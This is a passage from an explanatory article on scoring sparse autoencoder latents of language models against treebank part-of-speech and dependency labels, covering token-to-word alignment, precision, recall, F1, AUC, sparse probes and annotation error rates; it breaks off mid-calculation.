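# Part-of-speech and syntactic annotations as ground truth for dictionary latents

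## What dictionary latents and treebank labels are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity using many thousands of units called latents, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single thing a person could name, such as a topic, a programming language or a plural noun. The latents and their corresponding directions make up the dictionary. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which every word has grammatical labels, including its part of speech and its place in a tree that links the words of the sentence. If a latent seems to stand for a grammatical category, researchers can use a treebank to list the words on which it should be active.

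### From text to latents

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take up several. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, based on the token itself and the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation there. The word "play" therefore starts as the same vector in "they play" and "the play" but ends up with a different activation in each. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 numbers each. They recorded the activations at layer 30, near the end of the stack.

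Those numbers may not each have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one coordinate of the activation) in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set.

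A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $m$ latents, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

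The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make the following loss small, where $j$ runs over the numbers in the activation and $i$ over the latents:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

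Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is positive, or "fires", only when the match is good enough. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the rebuilt vector. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. It penalizes every active latent, so training pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues fix each direction at length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser, by shrinking their values and lengthening the directions to match.

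Suppose three latents fire on the token "books", with values 4, 2.5 and 1. The rebuilt activation is the decoder's bias plus 4 times the first latent's direction, 2.5 times the second's and 1 times the third's. Someone studying the model would like to be able to say that the first latent stands for plural nouns, the second for reading matter and the third for things people buy.

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and is penalized for the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents per token. The dictionaries that He and colleagues evaluated most closely had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Bondielli and colleagues used a dictionary with 131,072 latents, or 32 for each dimension of the activation.

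These equations don't refer to grammar or meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a particular structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for most machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. A person or another model has to work out what a latent stands for after training.

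### Why a latent needs an outside check

The usual way to describe a latent is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and identify what they share. This method can mislead, as was known before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested it on single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, using one vector per sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A description based on only one of these corpora would have been clear but wrong.

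Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a control in which they showed two annotators sets of ten sentences: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another. The far end of almost any direction therefore falls in a cluster of similar sentences, whether or not the model uses that direction.

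These were neurons and whole-sentence vectors, and latents may well do better, since sparsity is supposed to separate what neurons mix. But the control shows that a coherent set of top examples is too easy to get. A latent that fires on one token in a hundred will fire about 2,500 times in a treebank of 250,000 tokens, and the top twenty examples are less than 1% of those. If all twenty are plural nouns, the latent might still fire weakly on hundreds of verbs that the top examples don't show. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case in which the strongest examples for a model's output neurons hid a known bias and examples from the middle of the range revealed it. Top examples also don't show the nouns on which a supposed noun latent fails to fire.

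Lamsiyah and colleagues class a description that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is moderate when the description predicts where the latent will and won't fire on unseen text, and stronger when it also survives hard cases chosen to break it. Testing these predictions requires text in which the right answer is known for every token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that top examples show correlations, not causes, and a treebank has the same limit. It can show that a latent correlates with nouns, but only an intervention on the model can show that the latent has any effect.

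### One sentence with all its labels

Zeman (2026), in *Introduction to Dependency Grammar and Treebanks*, uses the sentence "They buy and sell books." to show what a treebank records. The table gives the sentence's labels under Universal Dependencies, the scheme Zeman follows. It also gives each word's depth and its tag in the older Penn Treebank scheme. Universal Dependencies' *CoNLL-U Format* shows these Penn tags for the same sentence.

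| Word | Part of speech (UD) | Penn tag | Head | Relation to head | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | PRON (pronoun) | PRP | buy | nsubj (subject) | 1 |
| buy | VERB | VBP | none | root | 0 |
| and | CCONJ (coordinating conjunction) | CC | sell | cc (conjunction) | 2 |
| sell | VERB | VBP | buy | conj (joined to an earlier item) | 1 |
| books | NOUN | NNS | buy | obj (object) | 1 |
| . | PUNCT (punctuation) | . | buy | punct | 1 |

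A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in grammar. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, trace a list of eight, including noun and verb, to a sketch of Greek grammar from about 100 BC. In a treebank, the label applies to a word as used in a particular sentence, not to its dictionary entry. "Play" can be a noun or a verb (Levshina, 2023), so the annotator has to decide which it is each time.

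The other columns describe the tree. Every word except the root, normally the main verb of the sentence, depends on exactly one other word, its head. The dependency relation is the name of that link. For example, "They" depends on "buy" as its subject. Syntactic depth is the number of links between a word and the root. The word "and" has a depth of two because it depends on "sell", which depends on the root, "buy".

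Most of the relevant labels come from two schemes. One is the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of American English that was begun in 1989 and grew to over 4.5 million words. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) list its 36 part-of-speech tags and 12 more for punctuation and currency symbols. The tags make fine distinctions within a word class. For example, NN is a singular noun, NNS is a plural noun, and verbs have six tags according to their form. For syntax, the Penn Treebank brackets words into phrases instead of linking each word to a head.

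Universal Dependencies (UD) started in 2014 with the aim of labelling similar constructions in the same way across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) sets out its 17 parts of speech and 37 relations. No language may add parts of speech, so finer distinctions such as number and tense are recorded separately as features. The November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). UD separates prepositions ("after lunch") from subordinating conjunctions ("after they left"), which share the single tag IN in Penn's scheme, so UD's parts of speech are not simply groupings of Penn tags.

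Both schemes contain open and closed classes. An open class readily gains new members, as English nouns and verbs do, while a closed class is a small and nearly fixed list. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* classifies adjectives, adverbs, interjections, nouns, proper nouns and verbs as open. Determiners, pronouns, auxiliaries, numerals, particles, prepositions and both kinds of conjunction are closed, and punctuation, symbols and a leftover tag X belong to neither group. The difference matters for latents because a closed class can consist of a handful of very common words. A latent that recognised only the word "and" would look like a fairly good latent for coordinating conjunctions, but one that recognised only a single noun would not look like a noun latent.

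### What a match would look like

If a latent stands for "noun" or "subject", it should fire on the tokens with that label and on no others. In symbols, latent $i$ matches category $c$ when, for every token $t$ with activation $\mathbf{x}_t$ and label $y_t$,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad y_t = c$$

In the example sentence, a noun latent should fire on "books" and stay at zero on the other five tokens, and a subject latent should fire only on "They". A real latent can miss tokens it should fire on, which lowers its recall, or fire on tokens it should not, which lowers its precision.

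Grammar suits this test unusually well. Bondielli and colleagues chose parts of speech because the categories are discrete, linguists can interpret them, and the labels come from an independent source. Their treebank, an English corpus called GUM, has 252,284 tokens from academic writing, news, legal texts, blogs and other genres. Every token has a tag, so one can check each time a latent fires or fails to fire. The annotators had never seen the model and had no stake in what its latents might mean. Few other concepts have labels like these. No corpus labels every token for irony or danger, for example, and if a researcher added such labels after looking at the latents, they would not be an independent check.

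When a latent and a label disagree, though, it is not obvious which is wrong. The latent may be wrong even if the model separates nouns from everything else, because the autoencoder, which is trained to use few latents per token, may divide nouns among several narrow latents or leave a general noun latent at zero wherever a more specific one fires. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against taking an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent, since a search for a grammatical distinction could also fail because of the choice of activations, the limits built into the dictionary, the training data or the encoder.

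The label may also be at fault, either because an annotator made a mistake or because it follows a convention that could have been different. Under the current version of UD, "and" in the example has a depth of 2. *CoNLL-U Format*, which follows the first version, attaches it to "buy", which gives a depth of 1. In the Prague style, which Zeman shows on a Czech translation of the sentence, the conjunction is the root and both verbs attach to it, so its depth is 0. A latent that tracked depth perfectly under one of these conventions would make errors under the other two. Main verbs raise a similar problem. "Sell" is as much a main verb as "buy", and Nivre and colleagues describe coordination in UD as essentially symmetric, but a tree can have only one root and "buy" comes first. A latent that correctly fired on both main verbs would be marked wrong on "sell" if scored against the root label.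 Nivre and colleagues acknowledge that many of the special relations, including coordination, are technical devices for fitting flat structures into a tree.

A language model learns to predict text, and it may do so without any unit that corresponds to "noun". Bondielli and colleagues observe that a part of speech is a bundle of lexical, morphological, syntactic and distributional properties, and one latent need not capture them all. The model may also group words differently from the tags. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on a large share of all tokens. For many of them in the early layers, a broad grammatical grouping predicts firing fairly well, with a score of about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The good predictors were a combined class of "meaningful" words and the class of nouns and proper nouns, while verbs alone predicted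 firing less well. A latent that follows the combined class would look like a poor noun latent when scored against the tag NOUN, although it may be a good latent for a category that has no tag.

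## How latents are matched to labels and scored

A treebank labels words, but a language model produces activations for tokens, and word and token boundaries often differ. The first step in scoring a latent is therefore to choose which activation represents each word. The next steps are to record which latents fire on which words, compute the scores, and check that a good score isn't due to chance.

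### Fitting tokens to words

A tokenizer can split even a familiar word into several tokens. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard".

Bondielli and colleagues line up words and tokens by character position. They run the raw sentence through the model, note where each token starts and ends, and look for tokens that share at least one character with the treebank word. If the word runs from $t_{\text{start}}$ to $t_{\text{end}}$ and a token from $s$ to $e$, they overlap when

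$$s < t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad e > t_{\text{start}}$$

The leftmost overlapping token then stands for the whole word. Bondielli and colleagues use this token because, they argue, the word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and averaging over the word's tokens might dilute the signal.

The first reason is weak for words split into several tokens. Llama 3 8B processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Har" can't reflect the "vard" that follows, and the word could still be "Harmony". A latent for proper nouns might reasonably activate only at the next token, and the leftmost rule would count that as a miss. English also marks much of its grammar at the ends of words, with suffixes such as "-ing" and "-ness".

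The model has processed the whole word by the last piece, but the activation there also reflects the fragment itself. Latents for a string like "vard" may therefore be active while a latent that fired on the first piece no longer is.

Averaging a latent's values across a word's pieces keeps something from every piece. Because these values are never negative, the average is above zero whenever the latent fired on any piece. If "fires" means "above zero", averaging therefore counts a word as a hit even when only one piece set the latent off. Compared with using one piece, this never lowers recall and may raise it, but it also adds false alarms, especially on long words.

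There is some evidence that the way activations are combined across a word matters. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examines a model that translates Finnish into English one character at a time. A classifier trained to predict parts of speech reached 88.16% accuracy from the activation at a word's last position and 94.80% from the average over all its positions. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary tokens, since *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) reports that words rarely split into more than four of them. That paper also tested small neural networks that learn how to combine the pieces. One kind worked well for morphology and another for tagging Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Neither paper studies latents, and a learned combination would make it harder to tell which latent fired on a word.

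Contractions cause a different problem, because the tokenizer may not split them where Universal Dependencies does. Universal Dependencies treats "don't" as two words, "do" and "n't". If the tokenizer splits it into "don" and "'t", the leftmost rule assigns the activation at "don" to both words, because both begin in that token. "Do" is an auxiliary and "n't" is a particle, so a latent for either category will be scored as wrong on one of them whether or not it fires.

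Gurnee and colleagues instead adapt the treebank's labels to the model's tokens, which avoids choosing one piece of each split word. But if every piece inherits its word's label, a word split into three pieces counts three times.

### The token-by-latent matrix

Once each word has an activation for every latent, the data form a table with a row for each word and a column for each latent. Each cell records how strongly that latent fired on that word. In the dictionary that Bondielli and colleagues used, 130,246 latents fired at least once on the GUM treebank, so their table has about 33 billion cells. Nearly all are zero, so software needs to store only the nonzero values.

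Comparing these strengths with yes-or-no labels requires a threshold. Bondielli and colleagues use zero, the natural choice, although it treats a faint activation the same as a strong one. Raising the threshold loses some correct hits but usually reduces false alarms. In a TopK dictionary, a latent that matches a word moderately well rises above zero only if few other latents match the word better.

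A dictionary's sparsity, like a threshold, affects the balance between precision and recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched a large set of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for latents that track a word's first letter, another property with a known right answer. Dictionaries with few latents active at a time tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with many active tended to have the reverse. So a latent's score partly reflects the sparsity setting chosen before training.

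### Scoring one latent

A threshold turns a latent into a yes-or-no classifier. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens, of which 40 are subordinating conjunctions such as "because" and "although". A latent fires on 50 tokens, including 32 of those conjunctions.

| | Subordinating conjunction | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Latent silent | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

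The 32 are true positives (TP), the 18 false positives (FP) and the 8 false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of conjunctions that the latent catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{32}{50} = 0.64 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{32}{40} = 0.80$$

F1 combines them in a single number that is high only when both are high:

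$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

Accuracy, the share of all tokens that the latent classifies correctly, would be a poor substitute. Most parts of speech cover a small share of the text, so almost any latent that is usually inactive will have high accuracy. In this example, the latent's accuracy is (32 + 942) / 1,000, or 97.4%. A latent that never fired would still score 96.0%, because it would classify all 960 of the other tokens correctly, but its recall would be zero.

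Precision and recall together are more informative than F1 alone. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied single neurons, read low precision with high recall as a sign that a unit tracks something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower. In the language model Pythia 6.9B, they found one neuron that fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Neither neuron matches a treebank category, but whether the errors were false positives or false negatives helped identify what each one responds to.

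Precision and F1 also depend on how common the category is in the test data, so scores from a resampled set aren't comparable with scores from running text. The latent above fires on 18 of the 960 tokens that aren't conjunctions, or 1.9%. If a researcher resampled the data so that a fifth of the tokens were conjunctions, the same latent's precision would rise to 0.91 and its F1 to 0.85. Gurnee and colleagues list that proportion for their part-of-speech tasks. They also describe a real case, a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. In the raw counts, titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

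The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids both the threshold and the dependence on frequency. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used it to compare classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on raw activations across 113 tasks, and found no consistent advantage for latents. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. For a latent, with ties counting half,

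$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_s) > f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_s) = f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)$$

where $s$ is a random conjunction and $t$ a random other token. A latent that never fires ties every time and gets 0.5. In the example, the latent fires on the conjunction and not on the other token in 78.5% of pairs. It is silent on both in 19.6%, and half of these count. It fires on both in 1.5%, and only for these pairs does the strength matter. The AUC is therefore about 0.89 however strongly the latent fires. That sounds much better than a precision of 0.64, although it describes the same latent. For rare categories, a high AUC is compatible with a large share of false alarms.

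### Probes that use several latents

A category may be spread over several latents, none of which scores well alone. A $k$-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ latents, can test for this. Setting $k = 1$ tests a single latent, and larger values measure how much additional latents improve the score. Chanin and colleagues treat a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 from one more latent as a sign that the category is split across latents.

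The hard part is choosing the $k$ latents. With 130,000 to choose from, there are over eight billion possible pairs, and trying every subset soon becomes impossible. Researchers therefore rank the units by a simple measure, take the top $k$ and train the probe on those. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples. For category $c$, with $T_c$ the tokens that carry the label and $T_{\bar c}$ the rest, the score of latent $i$ is

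$$s_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_{\bar c}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\bar c}} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) \,\right|$$

This is fast, but the score depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how reliably. For example, a latent that fires at strength 1 on every conjunction and nowhere else classifies perfectly and scores 1, while one that fires at strength 20 on a tenth of conjunctions and nowhere else scores 2 despite missing the other 90%.

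The ranking method seems to matter less than one might expect. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods on neurons from seven Pythia models, for over 100 properties including grammar, programming languages and facts about people. The table gives the average F1 on held-out data, using the best layer for each model and property.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
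|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the optimal subset | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

In the random row, eight neurons reached an F1 of 0.755, so a score of 0.75 from a probe with $k = 8$ would not be evidence that its neurons form a special group. Chanin and colleagues compared two ways of picking a single latent and got nearly identical results. One used the latent's weight in an L1 probe, and the other used how closely its encoder direction matched the direction of an ordinary probe.

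An L1 probe starts with every latent and lets training discard most of them. Bondielli and colleagues train one for each part of speech, to separate that tag from all the others ("one against the rest"). The probe gives each latent a weight $\beta_i$, adds up the weighted values, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(y_t = c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_i \beta_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)}$$

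Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\sum_i |\beta_i| \; + \; C \sum_t w_t \, \ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the penalty for a poor prediction on token $t$, and $C$, which Bondielli and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much prediction errors count relative to the first term, the L1 penalty on the weights. Because of the L1 penalty, a latent keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty on that weight. The factor $w_t$ compensates for rare categories by giving both classes the same total importance. With 40 conjunctions among 1,000 tokens, an error on a conjunction counts 24 times as much as the same error on another token, which tends to raise the probe's recall and lower its precision.

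Bondielli and colleagues then rank the positively weighted latents from largest weight to smallest. They use this ranking to measure how many latents it takes to cover a part of speech and how exclusively those latents fire on it.

### Picking the best of 100,000

A dictionary has so many latents that some will match a label by chance. If 100,000 latents had nothing to do with grammar and each fired on 10 random tokens out of the 1,000 in the example, their average precision for subordinating conjunctions would be 0.04, the fraction of tokens that are subordinating conjunctions. The chance that 5 or more of a latent's 10 tokens are conjunctions is about 1 in 58,000. Among 100,000 latents, we would therefore expect one or two to have a precision of at least 0.5, and a researcher who sorted by precision could mistake them for latents that detect conjunctions.

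F1 gives some protection, since a latent with 5 correct hits fires on only an eighth of the conjunctions and its F1 is 0.20. More data also helps, but rare categories stay rare in large treebanks. The 177,410 GUM tokens for which Bondielli and colleagues report classifier results include only 281 symbols.

The remedy is to choose latents on one set of tokens and score them on another, so that chance matches in the first set don't inflate the score. Bondielli and colleagues select their latents on GUM's training portion and check them on its test portion, and Chanin and colleagues hold back 20% of their words. Any further choices, such as a threshold, a value of $k$ or one dictionary among several, also need their own data. Kantamneni and colleagues make such choices on validation data and use the test data only for the final score. They warn that picking the best of many dictionaries by test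 score could have made latents appear to beat the alternatives.

Testing on held-out data from the same source can't reveal a coincidence that runs through the whole source. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space, and the same was true of the test portion. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. In a treebank, a latent that tracks legal prose could similarly score well on a tag that is common in legal prose. Scoring the latent separately in each of GUM's genres would reveal this.

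### What a large weight means

A latent's weight in an L1 probe describes what the latent adds to a particular combination, so ranking first by weight doesn't show that it is the model's latent for that category. The probe for subordinating conjunctions gave non-zero weights to 3,762 latents, and the size of each weight depends on all the others.

Suppose one latent fires on every preposition and subordinating conjunction, like the Penn tag IN, and another fires only on prepositions. A probe can identify subordinating conjunctions perfectly with a large positive weight on the first latent and an equally large negative weight on the second. The first latent would then rank highest for subordinating conjunctions. But the same GUM tokens contain 16,655 prepositions and 2,878 subordinating conjunctions, so its own precision would be 0.15.

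Ranking latents by probe weight can also miss good ones. If two latents fire on nearly the same tokens, the second adds little to the probe and may get a weight of zero, even though it would score just as well alone. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of sparse probes and suggest removing the chosen units and running the search again. Weights also depend on scale. A latent whose values are half as large needs twice the weight to have the same effect, so two equally reliable latents can end up far apart in the ranking.

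Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to the common practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking with that same probe, because a good result could come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. Latents have the same problem. A simple way to avoid it is to use the probe only to choose a latent, then compute that latent's own precision and recall on held-out tokens. Chanin and colleagues do essentially this and report an F1 of 0.81 for a latent that fires on words beginning with "s".

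A latent that scores well against a label may still be responding to particular words instead of the category. Researchers can test for this by giving words random labels. Antverg and Belinkov show that the information a probe can find differs from the information the model uses.

### Scores when the true features are known

With a real model, it is hard to tell whether an F1 of 0.85 against a treebank is a good score for a latent, because nobody knows whether the model has a "noun" feature for the latent to match. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) remove this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from features they define themselves.

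Their standard setup has 16,384 true features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Every artificial activation is a sum of the directions of the features that are present, on average 34 at a time, plus a constant. Some features are common and others rare, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only when its more general parent does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train dictionaries of 4,096 latents on these activations. They match each latent $j$ to the true feature whose direction is closest to its own:

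$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \, |\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{d}_i|$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, both of length one. They then score the latent as a classifier for that feature, with zero as the threshold. The match depends only on directions, so it can't benefit from lucky firings in the test data. A treebank offers no such directions, and there the match has to rest on the firings.

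The best dictionaries were Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first part of the dictionary must be able to rebuild the activation without the rest. Their average F1 was about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the dictionaries lost some information that the activations contained. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, since the probes had one tuned for each feature. The probes' average accuracy was 0.9998 and their average AUC was 0.9999, so their remaining errors would barely show on either measure.

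In the artificial data, as in the language models Chanin and colleagues had studied, recall rose and precision fell when more latents were active at a time. Matching Pursuit dictionaries reconstructed the activations most accurately but had poor F1 scores, so low reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how well a dictionary will match labels.

These conditions are favourable, because every feature is a single direction and there are no annotation errors or disputed categories. Even here, the best dictionaries average 0.88, so an F1 of 0.85 against a treebank doesn't show that a latent stands for something other than the label. The comparison is loose, however, because the benchmark matches each latent to a feature, while a treebank study matches each category to a latent. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own and are left out of the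 benchmark's average. A part of speech could also have no latent of its own.

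## How far the treebank labels can be trusted

Treebank labels come from annotators who follow written guidelines, usually while correcting a program's output. Their mistakes limit the score that even a perfect latent can reach. Annotators also follow conventions on questions such as whether "has" in "has left" counts as a verb, and a latent that departs from a convention may not be wrong.

### How often annotators err and disagree

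At the start of the Penn Treebank project, Marcus and colleagues tested reliability by having four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tag samples from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. When the annotators tagged from scratch, pairs of them disagreed on 7.2% of words on average, and each differed from a carefully corrected benchmark on 5.4%. When they corrected an automatic tagger's output instead, these figures fell to 4.1% and 4.0%, and the work took less than half as long, so the project used correction throughout. Marcus and colleagues put the error rate at about 3% for the whole corpus and well under 1% for two small parts that went through a second correction and a final check.

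Repeated text makes some of the errors easy to see. Dickinson and Meurers, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, searched the Treebank's Wall Street Journal articles for identical passages with different tags. One 224-word passage appears twice, with different tags on ten of its words. They examined 2,495 such discrepancies in passages of six words or more, judged 2,436 to be errors, and corrected 4,417 tags. The real total must be higher, because this method misses errors in wording that appears only once. For 140 of the discrepancies, the guidelines didn't settle which tag was right. "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" is tagged as a singular proper noun 42 times and a plural one 30 times, so no latent for plural proper nouns could match all the labels.

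Correcting a program's output can also bias the labels towards that program's choices, an effect Marcus and colleagues did not detect. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave trained students draft labels for 360 sentences by learners of English, without telling them whether a person or a program had written the draft. One tagger matched the labels based on human drafts for 95.3% of words and those based on its own drafts for 97.6%, which cut its apparent error rate by about half. Where the two sets of tags differed, judges who didn't know their origin preferred the human-based tag 64% of the time. Marcus and colleagues had instead found that correction gives more accurate tags. Their benchmark may have favoured correction, because it came from the Brown Corpus tags and their tagger had learned from the same corpus.

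To measure agreement without this influence, Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students label 300 Wall Street Journal sentences from scratch, with Penn tags and UD trees. Other students then reviewed each version separately. The table compares the results with the agreement between annotators and reviewers on the learner sentences.

| What was compared | Same tag | Same head | Same head and relation |
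|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent annotations | 94.78% | 93.07% | 88.32% |
| The same two after separate reviews | 95.65% | 94.17% | 90.33% |
| One annotation before and after review (learner sentences) | 98.24% | 97.16% | 94.81% |

The figure in the last row is probably higher because reviewers start from someone else's labels. The same caution applies to *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), which describes a treebank by some of the same people. Its reviewers left 98.83% of the universal part-of-speech tags unchanged.

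Agreement is also different from accuracy. If two annotators make mistakes independently and never make the same one, 95.65% agreement means that each is right about 97.8% of the time. But if they share a misunderstanding, they can agree on the wrong label.

In GUM, the English treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used, rules produced some of the labels, which is a further source of error. Its annotators, students at Georgetown University, originally used Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD. Peng and Zeldes (2019), in *All Roads Lead to UD*, converted these trees automatically and compared 8,300 tokens with hand-checked UD trees. The conversion gave 0.45% of tokens the wrong head and 0.42% the wrong relation. These low figures measure only conversion errors, not how often the students had misread a sentence. Rules also derived the universal parts of speech, partly from the tree, so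 a mistake in the tree could cause a mistake in the tag. For example, "that" became a determiner if it modified a noun and a pronoun if it stood alone.

Zeldes and Simonson (2016) point out in *Different Flavors of GUM* that genre affects the quality of both manual and automatic annotation, so an average error rate may not hold for the texts in which a particular latent fires. *GENTLE* (2023) adds 17,797 tokens from eight further genres to GUM's test material, which lets researchers check a latent outside the genres in which they found it.

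### Gold labels and automatic labels

Several studies of latents label their text with an automatic tool, such as the software library spaCy, instead of using a treebank. This lets researchers label as much text as they want, of any kind, but the labels are only as accurate as the tool.

Taggers do best on text like their training data. Berzak and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.24% for the Stanford tagger on Wall Street Journal text, which is higher than the agreement rate among their own annotators. But a tagger trained on the Penn Treebank also learns the treebank annotators' regular mistakes, and repeating them counts as correct on test data from the same source, so the higher figure doesn't show that the tagger is better than a person. On the learner sentences, the same tagger, now trained on web text, matched the human-based labels for 95.6% of words.

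Syntax trees are harder to get right than part-of-speech tags. When Peng and Zeldes ran the Stanford parser on plain text from GUM and converted its output to UD, just under 20% of tokens had errors. Even when they converted hand-corrected phrase trees, more than 10% of tokens had errors, so much of the error came from the conversion. Newer parsers do better. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (Zeldes and Schneider, 2023) reports that a parser trained on the English Web Treebank (EWT), the other large English UD corpus, found the right head and relation for 90.9% of words in EWT's test set, but for only 84.7% in GUM's.

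Errors in automatic labels can also make a latent look more accurate than it is. One of spaCy's English taggers is built on RoBERTa, itself a language model. If the tagger and the model under study mislabel an ambiguous word in the same way, a latent that repeats the mistake will count as correct. Human annotators are less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model, which is a good reason to prefer gold labels even when the overall error rates are similar.

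### The ceiling that errors impose

Suppose a treebank has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are truly subordinating conjunctions. The annotators miss 50 of these and wrongly add 100 other words, so 1,050 tokens carry the label and 950 of them deserve it. A perfect latent fires on the 1,000 true conjunctions and nowhere else. Measured against the labels, it gets

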